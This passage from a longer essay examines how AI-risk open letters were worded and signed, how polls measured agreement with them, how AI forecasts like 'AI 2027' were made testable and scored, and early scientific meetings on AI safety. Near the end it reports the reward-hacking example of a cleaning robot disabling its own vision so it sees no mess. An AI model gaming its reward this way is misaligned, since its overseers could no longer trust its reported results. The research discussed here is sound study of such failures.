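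Each omission made the statement acceptable to more people. Because it contained no policy, Altman could sign it and go on building AI, and Bengio, who had just called for a pause, could sign it too. It gave no timeline or probability, so it suited people who expected superintelligence in five years or in fifty, and people who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%. The drafters trimmed the text to make it as widely acceptable as possible, according to a launch-day report on techyes. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* adds that they wanted it to stand out amid discussion of many different aspects of AI.

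The drafters added only the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. It made clear that "extinction" was meant literally, not as a figure of speech for lost jobs, and it placed AI beside dangers that nobody calls science fiction. It also suggested a policy without naming one. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

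The signatories had agreed only that the risks belonged on the same list, but "alongside" could also be read to mean that the risks were comparable in scale. The center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's opening paragraph put AI "on a par" with pandemics and nuclear wars. Anyone who negotiates the wording of a joint statement should also get the signatories to approve the press release's headline.

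The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's trouble with false names. Critics complained that signing demanded little of the signatories. htxt, a South African technology site, observed that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed without saying they would stop developing their models. This is a good reason not to treat a chief executive's signature as proof of sincerity, but a weaker objection to the statement itself, which was meant to make concern easy to express.

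Governments held their first AI safety summit that November, but nobody can separate the effect of the 22-word statement from that of GPT-4 or the pause letter. The statement's influence on later drafters is easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* opens with almost the same explanation, including the phrase "common knowledge". OpenAI co-founder John Schulman used the phrase again in 2026 to explain why he had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

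### Demands that many people can read their own way

In its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute tried to keep the short form but include a demand again. Signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

The signatories were a mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton and Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. It names no heads of the leading AI companies, whose stated goal a prohibition would have blocked.

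The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said in the announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Bloomberg Law also described it as a call for a ban in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) that the risk of everyone dying would have to become very low, though not zero.

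The statement's wording allows all of these readings. It doesn't specify what share of scientists would count as a broad consensus or how to test for public support, so people who expect the conditions to be met by 2030 can sign it alongside people who think they never will be. A legislature would have to define those conditions. It would also have to decide how close to superintelligence researchers may come while they work out whether it can be safe, since they may not be able to settle that without building something similar.

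The companies kept building while the number of signatures rose from over 50,000 in a Center for AI Safety newsletter to 71,390 on the statement's own page (including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō) and 134,015 on the institute's website. Once anyone can sign online, a growing total shows that organisers are reaching people, but it is weak evidence of expert opinion.

The prohibition reappeared in March 2026 as one of 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The principles range from off-switches and labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for some executives. Long lists lose supporters quickly. If a sympathetic reader has a 95% chance of accepting each principle, independently of the others, only 18% of such readers will accept all 33 (0.95³³). The true share would be higher, because people who accept one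 principle tend to accept others, but many organisations would still object to at least one.

The drafters got round this by asking signatories to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, still had a reservation printed beside its name that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Bannon endorsed the declaration, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. The full list, published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), also includes a river club and several small businesses, and some organisations appear twice.

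The chief weakness of such a text is that a legislator can't tell which principles any endorser would fight for. A teachers' union that joined to protect children from manipulative chatbots has also endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, and may never do anything to support it. Besides the text, the institute was already spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*.

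In May, Bannon joined more than 60 other Trump allies in a very different letter, urging the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported. They gave up political breadth because they were writing to Trump, who might listen to them and could grant the demand himself.

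### Signatures from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) began with a narrow group, the employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work. The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, the statement's page lists 1,171, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 by 2 August.

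The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing later with a third party's support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) counts this among the drafters' key decisions, along with leaving out the full scale of the threat and choosing the verb "pace", which has fewer unwelcome associations than "pause" or "stop". He thinks the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories.

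Soares went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. He thought it was too weak to open by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories might mean machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it. Both wanted the text to mention an option to stop, but Mowshowitz accepted that the word would have put off many signatories.

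The organisers partly avoided the trade-off by publishing personal comments under the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI could write there that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" without committing more than a thousand colleagues to the same view. This keeps the shared demand modest while letting readers see how worried some signatories are. However, journalists tend to quote the most alarming comment, so the moderate signatories may still be associated with it.

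How much did a signature cost? Employees who criticise their industry normally take a risk, but Anthropic's chief executive signed this letter, OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI had helped to shape its language, as Axios reported. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
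- Google and DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

The share is highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive signed. That fits the idea that people are more willing to sign when it carries less risk, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. The headcounts include staff who don't work on models, so the percentages probably understate support among researchers. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed or just not bothered.

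Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief lists these complaints and says all of them have some merit. The statement answers the last one by pointing to competition, since each company might prefer that everyone slow down but could lose by slowing down alone.

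*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, not a system of government approval. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that other policymakers' reactions were mixed.

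Modest wording also made it easy to support other causes too. Days before "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Microsoft led a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies behind it, eventually including OpenAI. The two positions don't strictly conflict, but wide release of the most advanced models would make a coordinated slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A more specific version of either text might have forced OpenAI to choose between them.

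One commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that employees' letters can change government policy, but argued that they work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. The staff made a specific demand and backed it with a damaging threat, that they might leave for Microsoft, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed. So a group can ask for a lot and still get nearly everyone to sign if its members already agree on one remedy and it has something its target needs. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said public letters are useful to them because credible names help them justify acting.

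### Putting the sentence to the public

Pollsters have since asked the public about the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In an earlier poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cited in its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which put the same sentence to a self-selected audience at a Harvard book talk, cites two other results. A July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found 70% agreement. A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40%.

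Sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way for the voters and 6 for the students, too small to explain these gaps on its own. The surveys also sampled different populations and may have treated people with no view differently. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 15% neither agreed nor disagreed. Excluding them raises agreement from 59% to 69%, almost the same as in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The match may be a coincidence, because the other poll may also have had undecided respondents, but the rise shows how much a headline figure can depend on whether they are counted.

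Agreement shows that a respondent doesn't find the idea too absurd to endorse, but not how likely they think extinction is, since even a 1% chance could be reason enough to make preventing it a priority. It also doesn't show what they would give up to reduce the risk, or whether they had thought about it before the poll. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially on unfamiliar subjects. To learn how much the issue matters to respondents, a pollster would have to make them rank AI against other problems or divide a fixed budget among all the problems.

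Disagreement is just as easy to misread. Rethink Priorities put the sentence to a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, judging by the percentages about 340 people, the reasons included:

- Other priorities matter more: 36%
- AI won't cause extinction: 23.4%
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6%
- Humans will keep control: 8.8%
- AI brings benefits: 8.8%

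Only about 7% of everyone surveyed disagreed and said that AI would not cause extinction. Many more objected to the ranking. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others named climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people cited other priorities, compared with 28% of older people. That might help explain the Harvard result, though nobody has asked those students for their reasons.

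The comparison that helped the sentence sound serious to signatories therefore gave some members of the public a reason to reject it. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take the comparison to mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of risk, or only that it is among the risks governments manage. Some of those who disagreed might support action on AI if they weren't asked to compare it with other risks. Researchers could test this by showing the sentence with the comparison to one randomly chosen group and without it to another.

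The objection that advocates had faced for decades hardly came up. Only 2.9% of those who disagreed, about ten people, mentioned science fiction.

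## Stating a forecast so that it can be tested

Critics have long dismissed warnings about AI as science fiction. Some scholars also argue that predictions of transformative AI are prophecy because nothing could refute them. If the AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, believers can choose a later one, as religious sects have done with the end of the world.

Some of these predictions could be refuted. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they couldn't. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in 2023 without it. The complaint is fairer when applied to the general idea, which survived both failures because its supporters could always pick a later date.

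### Turning a prophecy into hypotheses

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, was an early attempt to answer the complaint. "The singularity" was then the usual name for a radical change in civilisation caused by accelerating technology. Critics mocked it as the "rapture of the nerds", and some called it a religious notion. The editors replied that scientists should first restate it as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", meaning that some possible observation would count against it. They sent 15 questions to economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, including what exactly the hypothesis claimed, what could refute it and which milestones should come first.

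The editors also printed 21 short replies, which follow 17 of the book's 19 main chapters. In these, critics and advocates answered each other. The economist Robin Hanson replied to a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was likely. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in the singularity, replied to a chapter called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". Vinge replied to one that compared belief in the singularity to religious faith held without regard to evidence.

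In the chapter that Hanson answered, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon split the idea into three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow; and if that process is uncontrolled, it could destroy everything people value. They declined to tell a detailed story about the future because a story with many steps can be improbable even when each step is likely.

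Splitting the idea made it easier to argue about, but not much easier to test. "Substantial" has no numerical threshold, and nobody can prove the claim about human-level AI wrong before 2100. A better test would use a near-term outcome about which the two sides make different predictions.

Theodore Modis, who wrote the chapter that Kurzweil answered, supplied a candidate. He argued that technologies follow an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. An S-curve looks exponential in its early stages, so both sides could point to the same data. But on the standard (logistic) S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology approaches its ceiling. The rate is 90% of its original value when the technology reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% when it reaches half. Researchers could therefore look for a falling growth rate well before the technology levelled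 off, although noisy data would hide the difference at first.

If someone gives an event a 20% chance, neither outcome proves them wrong. We can instead judge their accuracy by scoring many such forecasts together.

### A worked example

To make the claim "AI will soon do research by itself" testable, a forecaster has to replace "soon" with a date, choose a measure of research, set a threshold on that measure and attach a probability.

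The hard part is choosing a measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition is easy to understand, but no company is likely to run the comparison, so outsiders would have to guess the result.

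METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, offers a more measurable quantity called the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

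Anyone who forecasts this number should say which version of the test they mean. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also all software tasks, which are only part of research.

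A forecaster could instead measure how much AI speeds up researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking people how much AI helps them. In an April 2026 survey cited in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding speed-up at about 4 times on average, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But a speed-up measures how much AI helps a researcher, and the claim was about AI working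 alone.

A test by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, comes closer. In November 2026 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported giving six models real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The forecast could then read:

- **Date:** by 31 December 2027.
- **Measure:** Epoch AI's November 2026 work tasks, with no human help.
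- **Threshold:** at least one model meets the employee standard.
- **Probability:** 60% (an invented figure).

It also needs a rule for what happens if Epoch never repeats the test. The simplest is to cancel the forecast.

This version claims less than the original sentence, because a model could do one institute's tasks well and still be unable to choose a question worth studying. The forecaster should say so when publishing the forecast, because saying it afterwards will look like an excuse.

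Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does the same for a real forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. The essay tries to define the phrase precisely enough to make the prediction testable. It then sets out what would have to happen beforehand for the prediction to come true on time, so that readers can see whether it is failing before the final date. The essay concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true, but gives Anthropic some credit for making one.

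### Keeping score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score forecasts like these. The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49 or 0.09. Answering 50% always scores 0.25 and takes no knowledge of the event, so a forecaster whose average is higher than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

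Forecasters expect their best score when they announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. An advocate who believes 30% but announces 80% to get attention should expect to score 0.46 instead of 0.21. A sceptic who believes there is a small chance but announces zero should also expect a worse score.

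Forecasts also help people decide how far to change their minds. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will run whole research projects alone by 2030. They think a model is three times as likely to pass Epoch's test by the end of 2027 if AI will reach that point by 2030 as if it won't. If a model passes, their odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%.

They must also say how a failure would change their confidence. Suppose they put the chance of a pass at 60% if AI is on the way to running projects alone and at 20% if it isn't, which gives the same ratio of 3. The chances of a failure are 40% and 80%, so a failure halves the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. Anyone who would become more confident after a pass must become less confident after a failure. Writing down both numbers in advance is the best answer to the charge of prophecy, because it commits the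 forecaster to a result that would count against them.

### The record of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe the arrival of superintelligence in enough detail to be graded. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The team wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and had some standing as a forecaster. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the next few years could almost pass for a somewhat garbled history of them.

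A scenario this detailed was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, as Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned. If each of 15 independent predictions has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them will is under 4%. The AI Futures Project therefore graded its own scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it had predicted. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

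That average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged the real lead to be two months at most. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging them individually gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category and published the less flattering figure.

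By August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%. Some of this rise could reflect a change in which predictions they counted, because they had dropped older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which they had done badly. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They also conceded that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

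Outsiders also checked the scenario, and in autumn 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind it. Readers of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) were less impressed. METR had just measured GPT-5's time horizon at 25 minutes for 80% success, and one reader pointed out that a curve published with the scenario reached four hours by the end of the year. The forecasters later admitted that the graph contained an error. Progress was running at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central path from their actual model. This partly answers the criticism of the model, but it also means that readers had been testing a curve the model hadn't produced.

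In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a more basic criticism. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) then take no more than ten times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The predicted date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and barely on current measurements of AI. The forecasters accepted much of this in an August 2026 update. They acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the shape, that this can lead to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job. They now rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

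That measure is hard to use when the forecaster is still revising the starting point. AI's contribution to research scored only 17% in February. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start, not because growth had been much slower since.

The forecasters had also disagreed among themselves from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the scenario's timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

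The authors' dates have since moved in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 the most likely year, Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
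| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The December date came with a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of this change. The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the outcome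 is uncertain.

In making these revisions, the forecasters published the old numbers, explained what had changed and set a new date close enough to check. That distinguishes them from a sect that postpones its prophecy, though critics can still present the revisions as moving the date.

Many people read the title of the scenario "AI 2027" as a prediction that AI would take off in 2027. Alexander had said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and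 there is an 80% chance that the event does not happen in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the team's complaint that the press had misreported their later update. Reporters had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which exaggerated the change. Stating the median on the front page would have prevented much of this confusion.

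### How other forecasters did

"AI 2027" came from a handful of people, but Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though few had much. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. These are roughly the views that critics call prophecy, so it is useful to check how accurate the group's forecasts for 2025 were.

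| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
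| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column shows how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, so about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. They came close to that on most of the benchmarks but were far too confident about revenue, and the companies earned nearly twice the median forecast. The group underestimated revenue and hacking, but overestimated how much the public would care.

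The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasts need a cancellation rule to cover such cases.

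The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a comparison with more senior people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the three-year panel in June 2025. The institute regularly questions more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) and 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their reasoning, and the institute repeats some questions to see whether answers change.

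In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks after the round opened, most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

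Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, had a similar experience. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at 50% success, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. In February METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the record when Cotra made the forecast. With ten months left, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

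The error range on the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers both almost no progress and progress well beyond Cotra's boldest guess. METR had too few very long tasks to tell the best models apart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If a forecaster sets a threshold near the top of an existing test, it may be impossible to tell on the forecast date whether a model has crossed it.

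### How wording changes the answer

The panel's first round included a question about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways, though it can handle about half the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

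The experts had instead been asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert could answer 23% for the rapid scenario because they saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would choose it, and otherwise expected nobody to, which averages out to 23% of the votes. Another could give the same answer while being certain that progress would be moderate, because they expected 23% of panellists to misjudge it as rapid.

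Critics, including titotal, made this criticism, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the announcement and the report. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, arguing that a later vote by the panel lets researchers resolve and reward forecasts that can't be settled with statistics. That is an advantage, but the result is a forecast of a vote and has to be labelled as one.

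Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that the question offered nothing slower. The author replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, readers of the same paragraph disagreed about whether it described the present or an ambitious future, so their percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

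Answers about small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median respondent reportedly put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the answers differ by a factor of 750,000. The odds version also listed the chances of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so the format may not explain the whole difference. People who think in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, while a list of rare events encourages very small numbers. Neither median reliably shows what the public believes. A pollster who wants a usable figure should ask both ways and publish both results.

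### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scoring can't test a forecast of extinction from AI, however the forecast is worded, because nobody would be left to compute the score if AI killed everyone. People can only compute scores if extinction hasn't happened, so a forecaster who always answers 0% will beat anyone who gives a higher probability, however large the real risk is.

Survival is weak evidence of safety. If Hinton's 10% risk over 20 years is spread evenly, the chance of getting through any one year is about 99.5%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. A safe year should therefore hardly change anyone's mind.

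Advocates can test only the earlier steps, such as what AI can do, how fast it improves and whether it follows instructions. These tests help only where the two sides expect different results. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups differed only slightly in accuracy, and that difference could easily have been chance.

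People can also agree about benchmarks and draw opposite conclusions from them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who has argued that full automation is decades away, disagree about how much a high score reveals about real work. If both expect a model to get 90% on a test, a score of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change either's view. They would learn more from a question they disagree on, such as whether an AI company will still be hiring human researchers in 2028. Both sides have to help find such questions, and Lifland and his co-authors have since written a joint article with some of their critics.

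## Choosing between scientific standing and public attention

Scientists tend to trust claims that are narrow, hedged and open to checking, but such claims make dull headlines. A researcher who says "AI will kill everyone" gives reporters a good headline but may lose the respect of colleagues who would have listened to something more careful. Advocates have therefore often assumed that they must choose between scientific standing and public attention, and they have now tried both routes for long enough to test that assumption.

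### A sceptical panel and a closed meeting

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about it. The panel included the well-known researchers Tom Dietterich, Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni. After months of emails and phone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

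Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel and reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. Researchers at the time openly called their own progress disappointing. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

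The panel rejected the alarm but still endorsed part of what the alarmed wanted. It wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that they would produce fewer surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", to help researchers work out how likely one was. The chairs gave no probability for the outcomes they called unlikely and named no development that should make scientists reconsider, which made it hard to say later whether the panel had been wrong.

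Horvitz and Selman also helped to organise the next step, a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, as did all three founders of DeepMind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. This let researchers discuss superintelligence seriously without seeing their remarks in a newspaper the next day.

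The programme started with easier subjects. Economists discussed jobs on the first afternoon, and the next morning was about how and when people might build human-level AI. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came late on the second day, after the participants had spent two lunch breaks together on the beach. Its speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype.

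The meeting led to the 2015 research letter. Etzioni signed it, and CSER lists Horvitz, Dietterich and Boden among the other signatories, so at least four members of the sceptical panel signed. The letter asked only for more research, much as the panel had in 2009, so they could have signed without changing their minds. But they were now willing to sign alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had spent years warning that superintelligence could kill everyone.

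The meeting was possible because it was private, but this also limited its use as evidence. Outsiders could read the letter and some of the slides, but they couldn't find out who had objected to what or whether anyone had answered the objections.

### Vases instead of paperclips

Two of the people in San Juan, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, helped to write the paper that did most to make the subject respectable in machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They mentioned the debate about superintelligence but set it aside, because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices, which could go wrong in five ways:

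- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Oversight:** it can't ask a human about every object it might throw away.
- **Exploration:** it tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
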